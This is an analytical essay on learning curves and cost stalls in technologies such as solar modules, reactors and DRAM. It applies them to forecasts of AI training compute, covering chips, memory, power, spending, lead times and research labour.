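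Schmidt also thinks a product must be somewhat complex to manufacture to have a high learning rate. A stone axe takes about five steps to make, which leaves little to improve, while a solar module takes hundreds. This would help explain why chips and memory improved so quickly for so long, though Schmidt was describing research that was still unpublished.

The typology fits the contrast between solar modules and reactors, but it explains differences within each type much less well. Schmidt puts combined-cycle gas plants in the same complex category as nuclear plants, yet gas plants got much cheaper in the 1990s. Coal plants are complex too, and coal-fired electricity got cheaper for decades before its cost stopped falling. Costs also diverged among reactors of similar complexity. They rose steeply in the United States, while Phenomenal World (2023) reports that recent construction programmes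 in India and South Korea kept them flat or cut them by 1–2% a year.

The typology also can't show when a stall starts or ends. Solar modules were just as simple and standardised in 2006 as in 2002. Technologies can change type, as wind turbines did when manufacturers settled on standard platforms, but this usually takes many years.

Even the average learning rate of a single technology is uncertain. In 2015 Edward Rubin and colleagues reviewed published learning rates for 11 ways of generating electricity. Estimates for solar panels ranged from 10% to 47%. After five doublings, a learning rate of 10% leaves 59% of the original cost, and a rate of 47% leaves 4%. Estimates for onshore wind ranged from −11% to 32%, and Goff notes that the ranges for nuclear and combined-cycle gas plants also include negative values. Studies of different periods, countries and units of cost produce different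 rates, so a forecast based on one published rate may depend mostly on the period studied.

An analyst could apply the typology before a stall, because it depends on a product's design, not its price history. But Malhotra and Schmidt developed it after reviewing the learning rates it explains, and they call for more systematic and replicable ways to measure both features. The best check so far is the hindcast by Sievert and colleagues, which covered only three renewable technologies.

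### Parts that can only improve together

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) presents a mathematical model of complexity. In the model, a product has many parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and redesigns it, which also changes the parts that depend on it. Each changed part gets a new random cost, and the inventor keeps the new versions only if their combined cost is lower than before.

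Suppose the new cost of a part is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. If the part now costs a tenth of the maximum, one try in ten will improve it. If two such parts have to change together, both new costs must be low enough, and only one try in 50 will succeed.

| Parts that change together (d) | Tries per success, each part at 1/10 of its maximum cost | Tries per success, each part at 1/20 | Long-run learning rate |
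|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 50 | 200 | 29% |
| 3 | 222 | 1,778 | 21% |

Each halving of cost makes success 2^d times rarer. With d = 3, the next halving takes eight times as many tries, or three doublings, which works out to a fall of 21% per doubling. In general,

C ∝ N^(−1/(γ·d))

where N is the number of tries and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part (γ = 1 in the table). If the number of tries rises in proportion to cumulative production, this is Wright's law with b = 1/(γ·d). The total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate.

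In real products, some parts are harder to change than others. A part can improve when an inventor redesigns it or when a change elsewhere affects it, so its progress depends on whichever route is easiest. The part that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, eventually makes up most of the product's cost and determines how fast the whole product improves.

In simulations of a seven-part product with one such part, the cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly with a rare successful attempt. Products with several equally difficult parts improved much more steadily. A long flat period can therefore result from bad luck rather than a shortage or a physical limit, and nobody could tell it from a lasting stall by watching the price.

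McNerney and colleagues did not test the model's main prediction. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) tested it using the 100 most-cited patents in each of 27 fields, whose performance had improved by 3–65% a year. The study counted six words that often signal a conflict between parts: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". Fields where these words were rarer tended to improve faster. The improvement rate had a correlation of 0.56 with the inverse of the word count, which therefore accounts for about 31% of the variation in the rate.

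That supports the theory, but word counts are a crude measure. CT and MRI scanners were among the fields with the lowest counts, even though both are complex machines. The patents and the improvement rates also cover the same decades, so the study doesn't show that early patents could have predicted later progress.

Basnet and Magee also describe the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation of why chips differ from engines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can keep connected parts from disturbing each other. In a high-power machine, parts must match closely to transfer energy efficiently, and side effects such as heat and vibration can be nearly as powerful as the machine's main function. Chips arguably lost some of this advantage in the mid-2000s, when the heat from millions of transistors began to limit how fast any of them could run.

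The model fits the fast progress of chips and the slow progress of large machines. It can't explain rising costs, because it assumes that inventors reject every change that makes a product more expensive. It also sets no floor on costs, so it doesn't capture the effect of coal prices. It could explain the slowdown in DRAM if shrinking the cell forced engineers to change more things together, but nobody has measured whether it did. Using the model to make predictions requires a map of which parts affect which. Few such maps are public, because drawing one requires long interviews with engineers.

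### Systems whose parts learn differently

Another approach is to forecast each part of a system separately. Atouife and Jenkins divide the cost of an electrolyser project into the stack, where electricity splits the water; the supporting equipment; and engineering and construction. They assume a 20% learning rate for the stack and 10% for the other two. They base these illustrative rates on similar products because electrolysers are too new for a reliable estimate.

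Their figures show how much a cost forecast depends on which electrolysers count as experience. PEM electrolysers use a membrane coated with platinum and iridium, while the older alkaline type relies mainly on nickel. At a 20% learning rate, halving the cost of a PEM stack takes about 3.1 doublings, an 8.6-fold increase in cumulative capacity. If PEM makers learn only from the 1 gigawatt of PEM stacks already built, they need to reach roughly 9 gigawatts, which takes about $3 billion of stack purchases. If all types share one curve, the starting point is 24 gigawatts and the halving takes about $60 billion. The choice of starting point could therefore determine whether a forecaster expects rapid progress or a near-stall.

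Location raises the same problem. Factories can sell stacks anywhere, but construction depends on local workers, permits and suppliers. If each country has to learn separately, the United States would need to build 54 gigawatts of electrolysers to bring its non-stack costs down to $1,000 per kilowatt. If countries learn from one another, reaching that level would take 189 gigawatts worldwide, but other countries would build much of it.

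The rest of a system may not learn more slowly than its main component. Atouife and Jenkins cite evidence that it often did in solar power, but *Will national renewable costs continue declining* (2025) finds that the costs of solar modules and of everything else in a solar installation have both fallen about 12% a year since 1990. This finding also fits the typology poorly, since mounting and wiring need more customisation than modules do.

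Of the three approaches, dividing up the cost would have given the most useful warning about coal. An analyst in the 1960s could have seen that thermal efficiency, the main source of savings, had stopped rising while electricity was still getting cheaper. The limit on efficiency was partly economic. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* suggests that utilities stopped raising efficiency when the extra cost of a more efficient plant outweighed the fuel savings.

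The same analyst would have missed the later rise in construction costs. Breaking down solar costs in 2003 would have shown silicon's share of the module price, but not the coming silicon shortage. The method identifies which cost components matter, but the forecaster still has to predict how each will change.

### Warning signs

The best warning sign of a lasting stall in these cases is that parts that can't improve make up a growing share of the cost. The limit on those parts has to be lasting, because a temporary shortage can also raise a part's share. Silicon's share of solar module costs rose during the silicon shortage, then fell when supply recovered.

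Slower growth in production is a weaker sign of a lasting stall, but it has some statistical support. Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues compared energy technologies at different stages of growth in *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*. When growth stopped accelerating and became steady, the yearly fall in cost sped up in only 6 of 19 series, even though the learning rate rose in 10 of 17. Wright's law predicts that costs fall more slowly each year, at a given learning rate, when cumulative production takes longer to double. The evidence is limited, since a fair coin would produce six or fewer heads in 19 tosses about 8% of the time, and 17 of the series cover single countries or regions. Production growth did not slow in this way during the solar pause, which turned out to be temporary.

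Having few suppliers seems to predict price spikes better than it predicts lasting stalls. Makers of polysilicon, memory and gas turbines had suffered from earlier gluts and were slow to expand. Climateer argues that high barriers to entry also reduce the pressure to cut costs. That is plausible, but AI chips are a strong counterexample, because they depend on TSMC and ASML and their performance per dollar still kept rising quickly.

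Long construction times make shortages last longer and give engineers fewer chances to learn. A shortage can also last much longer than construction takes, as the solar silicon shortage did because producers held out for contracts before expanding their plants. Construction times that keep getting longer are a worse sign than ones that are merely long, but they often appear after costs have started to rise. French reactors were already becoming more expensive in the 1970s, when the average construction time had barely changed.

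Twelve cases can't show how often these signs are right. The cases were included because something interesting happened to them, and a sign that appears before most stalls may also appear in many products that never stalled. Some cases also overlap, with two involving reactors and two involving DRAM. Even if the twelve were a random sample, four lasting stalls would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from 10% to 65%. The sample and the large cost databases both mostly leave out products that never had a learning curve, although Our World in Data points out that most technologies, including bicycles and fridges, don't follow Wright's law.

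### Chips, memory, power and data

With those limits in mind, the table classifies the inputs to AI by cause and by their closest precedent.

| Input | Kind of stall | Closest precedent | Likely course | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, performance per dollar | None so far | Its own pause in 2023–24 | Keeps improving, probably more slowly | High to 2028, moderate after |
| DRAM, price since 2025 | Pause | Solar silicon | Falls after new factories open | Fairly high |
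| DRAM, long-run decline | Lasting slowdown | Coal plant efficiency | Stays slow without a new cell design | Moderate |
| HBM | Unclear | None | Unclear | Low |
| Gas turbines | Probably a pause | Combined-cycle plants in the 1980s | Prices ease in the 2030s | Moderate |
| Power plant construction and grid lines | Possibly lasting | Reactors and coal plants | Stays expensive and slow | Low to moderate |
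| Human-written text | Lasting limit | None, since it has no learning curve | Stock grows slowly | High, but low for the date it runs out |
| Training tasks and environments | Unknown | None | Unclear | Very low |

One clear warning sign in AI chips is that memory, which improves more slowly than logic, accounts for a growing share of component spending. This problem is milder than the one coal plants had, because DRAM prices should start falling again, whereas coal prices never had a downward trend.

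The current rise in DRAM prices mostly reflects higher profit margins, and new factories should bring prices down. But they won't remove the physical cause of the slower long-run decline, so prices will probably fall sharply and then go back to declining more slowly than they once did.

HBM is harder to classify as a pause or a lasting stall. It consists of DRAM chips, and manufacturers have already made so many of those that further output adds few doublings. Stacking and bonding the chips is newer and could improve quickly. Two years of rising prices during a boom can't show which effect will be larger.

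Power equipment is made in factories and installed by crews on site. Turbine prices have fallen after an earlier rise and could do so again. Construction has a much worse record, and it depends on local permits and labour. Transformers may improve slowly even after the shortage ends, since electric power transmission had the second-highest count of conflict words in Basnet and Magee's study. Solar panels and batteries avoid some of these problems because more of the work is done in factories.

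Companies can't manufacture more human writing, so that limit will last, although they may find that they need less of it. The limit on training tasks could be temporary or lasting. Software can mass-produce simple tasks, but hard ones are more like customised products, because experts have to design and check each one. There is no price history yet to show whether this limit will last.

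## How much a lagging input slows AI

In August 2024, Epoch AI forecast that by 2030 a company could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. This would continue the trend of fourfold growth a year. Epoch AI also estimated how large a training run each input would allow, so we can now check the forecast input by input.

### The 2024 forecast after two years

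| Limit | Largest run possible in 2030 (operations) | Supply behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2–45 gigawatts for one run, split between sites |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Equivalent of 20–400 million Nvidia H100s |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Chips connected much as they are today |

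Latency limits the size of a training run because a model learns from text in batches, and each batch has to wait for the one before. This limit is still distant. If a batch takes a tenth of a second, a nine-month run has time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that allows a run of about 6 × 10³¹ operations, 300 times the forecast.

Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit in 2030, followed by chips. By late 2026 the most serious shortage was in memory. That doesn't contradict a forecast for 2030, and Epoch AI had already named packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacles to making more AI chips. Executives' complaints collected by Tunguz, an investor, show that the shortages they faced also changed over time. In February 2025 OpenAI was out of chips, and later that year Microsoft had chips but no powered buildings to put them in. By February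 2026 Alphabet's chief executive was worried about power, land and supply chains.

Supply has grown quickly despite these shortages. The 2024 forecast assumed that AI chip production would grow 30–100% a year and that chips would become 44% faster each year. Together, these imply that the computing capacity sold would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. The measured rate since 2024 is 2.5-fold. TSMC had planned to expand its advanced packaging capacity by 60% a year but nearly doubled it in 2025.

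A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. If one company can get a fifth of the world's supply, the world needs about 100 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in that year. If annual sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026 and then stayed at that level, the total would pass 100 million in 2028. A memory shortage that lasts through 2027 is therefore unlikely to make the forecast fail.

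The estimate for power now looks too low. Epoch AI's central projection was that American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2030. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, so these two companies alone could have a third or more of that capacity four years earlier.

Epoch AI was probably too generous in assuming that a company could use 80% of its computing power for a single training run. Its later report *AI in 2030* found that 60–80% had gone to inference (running finished models for users). If only 20–40% is available for training, the central estimate for chips falls from 9 × 10²⁹ operations to between 2 × 10²⁹ and 5 × 10²⁹, which is still enough.

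The largest training run would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025 to reach the forecast by mid-2030. That is somewhat slower than the old trend. Companies reveal little about their newest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are on course.

Epoch AI updated its forecast in *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind. It expected a training run of about 10²⁹ operations in 2030, half its earlier figure, using about 10 gigawatts of power and hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch described this as 1,000 times the compute of the largest existing models, but the run would use only 200 times the compute of Grok 4.

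According to the update, a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way. If the compute used in such runs grows 4.5-fold a year and total capacity grows 2.3-fold, as the report projected, a single run would need all of the world's capacity by early 2031. Growth in training compute must therefore slow within a few years unless total capacity grows much faster.

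### Where growth in training compute comes from

The compute used in a training run is the product of three things:

compute = spending on hardware × performance per dollar × length of run

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that training runs became about 1.4 times as long each year. Dividing the growth in compute by 1.4, and then by 1.49 for the recent 49% yearly gain in price-performance, gives the growth in hardware spending.

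| Source of growth | Yearly growth | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the hardware used at one time | 2.4× | 54% |
| Price-performance | 1.49× | 25% |
| Length of run | 1.4× | 21% |
| Training compute | 5× | 100% |

The shares compare logarithms because the factors multiply. The 2.4 is what remains after dividing out the other two factors, so it also includes gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. The cost of a run depends on how much hardware it occupies and for how long, so these figures imply that training costs grow about 3.4-fold a year (2.4 × 1.4), close to the 3.5-fold growth that Epoch AI reports.

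Run length will probably stop growing first. A company that starts a run later can use better chips and methods, so a very long run risks being worse than a shorter one that finishes on the same day. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends on a given date is worth

L·e^(−gL)

This is largest when the run length L is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year, and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the old trend, leading runs would have reached that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. But *AI in 2030* cites reports that leading runs had already settled at about two months, so growth from longer runs may have ended early.

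The next table shows how the growth of training compute would slow as each source of growth stops.

| What continues to grow | Training compute, yearly growth | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, price-performance and run length | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Spending and price-performance | 3.6× | 1.8 years |
| Price-performance, with spending up 50% a year | 2.2× | 2.9 years |
| Price-performance only, at 49% a year | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
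| Price-performance only, at 35% a year | 1.35× | 7.7 years |

The second row roughly agrees with Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, which found growth of 3.2-fold a year (range 2.3 to 4.3) for runs of a fixed length. Growth slows much more when spending levels off, which removes more than half of the growth at once. A shortage of memory or power matters mostly because it makes each dollar buy less.

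### Money and lead times

AI companies are still increasing their spending quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection.

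Capital spending can't keep growing like this for long without much higher revenue. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to expand further.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's computing power. They had 15–20% of working capacity at the end of 2025, so they can keep outgrowing the industry for a few more years. Epoch AI points out that after that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. If price-performance rises 49% a year, yearly spending would have to grow 2.7-fold for the capacity sold to grow fourfold. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, the last being about 7%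 of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow sooner because larger projects take longer. Investors are unsure how much AI will earn, so they prefer to expand in stages and see the results of each stage before paying for the next. As projects grow, investors wait longer for those results.

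| How a company gets more compute | Its investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buys chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Builds a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Builds a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pays for a major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pays for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

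Epoch AI estimated from this list that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same date. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes just over five increases of 2.2-fold, and the first takes a year. Suppose that each tenfold increase adds a year to the time needed for the next 2.2-fold increase. Because 2.2-fold is about a third of tenfold on a logarithmic scale, each 2.2-fold increase then takes 0.34 years longer than the last, and the expansion takes a little over nine years. If a tenfold increase adds only four months, which Epoch AI also considers plausible, the total reaches $1 trillion in early 2032.

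So far the slowdown has not appeared. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Companies have also signed large contracts without waiting for results. In April 2026 alone, Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with both Amazon and Google.

Some of this growth avoided long lead times because the computing capacity already existed. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The table's assumption that renting works only for small projects was wrong. But renting a rival's data centre doesn't add to the world's supply of computing power, so the argument about lead times could still be right for the industry as a whole.

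### The years after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) describes what would happen if spending reached its limit. Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, as their cost rose 2.35-fold and price-performance improved about 1.4-fold. At that pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov called borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would probably require a huge commercial success.

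If spending stops growing, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance. Systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050. At the more recent price-performance gain of 49% a year, it would take 19 years.

The first part of this projection has been fairly accurate so far. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and, on its dashboard, 1.5 million by November 2026. That is about 3.5-fold growth a year.

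Readers of the essay raised two good objections about the later years. One pointed out that much of the price of AI chips is profit, which would shrink if demand stopped growing. Nesov replied that even removing a 60% margin would shorten his 22-year estimate for the second 2,000-fold increase in computing power by only 2.8 years. Another reader calculated from the supply side that if factories made 30% more chip area each year and each square millimetre became 20% faster, computing power would grow 1.56-fold a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years, which is less than Nesov's estimate but still a severe slowdown.

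Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could make up for slower growth. In one study, models trained this way did better than the original model when given a few attempts at a problem, but worse when given many. This suggested the training mostly made models better at finding answers they could already produce. Later evidence is more favourable. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without such training. The index can't show how long the faster rate will last.

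### What could make up for slower growth

Better training methods matter most because they get more out of each unit of compute. Epoch AI estimates that they improve efficiency threefold a year, with a range of two to six. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold. If spending levels off and only price-performance and methods improve, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year.

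But researchers need compute to find better methods. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so testing them properly takes large experiments. *AI in 2030* cites some evidence that better methods depend on growth in compute. If they do, the threefold gain would also shrink when spending stalled, but probably after a delay.

Cheaper inference helps by freeing chips for training. The price of a token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Elsewhere Epoch AI reports declines of ninefold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Much of the decline comes from smaller models matching older, larger ones, so it doesn't make the newest and largest models equally cheap to run.

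New chip suppliers help less than one would expect from their sales. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Together, those chips have as much computing power as 2 million H100s. They give buyers an alternative to Nvidia, but they need the same packaging and memory as Nvidia's chips, so another designer increases competition for memory without adding to the supply.

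AI systems could also do more of the research themselves. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is evidence that AI systems can't yet replace researchers entirely, but a system can save researchers a lot of time without meeting that standard.

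### When one input can replace another

How much a lagging input matters depends on whether other inputs can replace it. Suppose an AI company starts with 100 units each of chips, memory and power. Chips double every year, while memory grows 50% and power 30%. After three years it has 800 units of chips, 338 of memory and 220 of power. If each unit of output needs one unit of every input, output is 220 and has grown only 30% a year. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If any input could replace any other one for one, they would be perfect substitutes, and output would equal the average of the three, 453 units.

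Inside a data centre, inputs are close to perfect complements. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. Before efficiency losses, the time to serve B users at once is

time = max(1.5·B, 869 + 0.5·B) milliseconds

The first term is the time for calculation, and the second is the time to move data in and out of memory. With 400 users, calculation takes 600 milliseconds and moving data takes 1,069, so faster processors would not reduce the total. Doubling the memory speed would cut it to 600 milliseconds, where calculation becomes the limit. Calculation is already the limit with 1,200 users, because it takes 1,800 milliseconds while moving data takes 1,469, so faster memory would not help.

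For a whole industry, inputs are easier to replace. A Stanford course page applies the rule that output grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input to the entire supply of AI computing. In its example, energy capacity grows 15% a year, so usable compute does too. But the computing capacity sold has been growing 150% a year. The rule fails because AI companies use only part of the world's electricity, memory and wafers, and can outbid other buyers. They can also use batteries in place of a grid connection, or choose models that need less memory.

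Outbidding other buyers has limits when supply barely grows. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from memory chips (DRAM) was 369% higher than a year earlier, but shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. AI companies could therefore get much more memory only if other buyers got less.

Higher prices also encourage suppliers to expand. In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion that year, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and later raised this to $60–64 billion. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. An input that is hard to replace within one or two years may be much easier to replace within five.

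### Compute and research labour

The same question decides whether AI researchers could keep progress going without more chips. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. A standard formula for research output, with equal weight on labour (L) and compute (K), is

output = (0.5·L^ρ + 0.5·K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

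Suppose AI multiplies research labour while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much labour AI adds, but if it is above 1, there is no ceiling. Small differences in elasticity therefore have little effect on output when the amount of automation is modest, but an enormous effect when it is very large.

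Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes. When they accounted for experiments on leading models needing more compute as those models grow, the estimate was −0.10, which is effectively zero and makes the two inputs complements.

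The two estimates lead to opposite predictions, and data from four companies aren't enough to show which is right. The answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from small models hold for large ones, many AI researchers could make rapid progress with a fixed stock of chips. If researchers must test each important idea at full scale, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

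### Demand for inference

Users compete with researchers for the same chips, and users' demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens users process grows about tenfold. Memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and raw compute 3.4-fold, so compute sets the long-run growth rate of capacity in this estimate.

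It is much harder to say when demand will exceed supply. Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, 6 billion for typical coding tasks and 500 million for very long ones. Epoch AI's rough estimates of demand run from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. If capacity starts at 6 billion and the two growth rates above hold, demand would catch up in about five months at the high estimate and three years at the low one.

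The supply of computing power appears to have been tight already in 2026. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% by May, although older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear. Anthropic also reduced some customers' quotas at busy times. However, part of the tenfold growth in tokens comes from small, cheap models, so it overstates the growth in demand for computing power.

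A shortage of inference capacity could slow training in the short term, because companies earn money immediately by using chips to serve users instead of training models. But strong demand is also the best hope of financing larger training runs, since the revenue could pay for more chips later. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps explain how it could afford so much compute.

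### From slower compute to later capabilities

To estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI, a forecaster has to assume how fast training methods will improve. Suppose capabilities improve in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which now grows 15-fold a year. If spending levels off but methods keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and progress that would have taken four years takes a little over seven. If progress in methods slows in proportion to compute, the same progress takes 16 years.

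*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, makes the second assumption. It uses a measure called the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in the paper's forecasting model, a slowdown in compute growth slows the growth of time horizons in proportion. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, AI models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies.

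The estimated delay is probably too long. The model rules out AI doing enough research to speed up its own progress, and the length of tasks that newer AI systems can complete has grown faster than the trend up to 2025. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rose faster after 2024, even though growth in the computing capacity sold had fallen from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year. This is only weak evidence that capabilities can grow faster than compute, because the leading companies' own compute kept growing about fourfold a year.

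Any slowdown is also likely to take time to show, because companies need time to learn to use a much larger cluster well, and they keep finding better methods through experiments on the chips they already have. One reader of Nesov's essay guessed that if growth in compute slowed greatly by 2029, progress would become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. They also guessed that if companies stopped adding both chips and staff today, progress in methods would take two or three years to fall to half its present rate.
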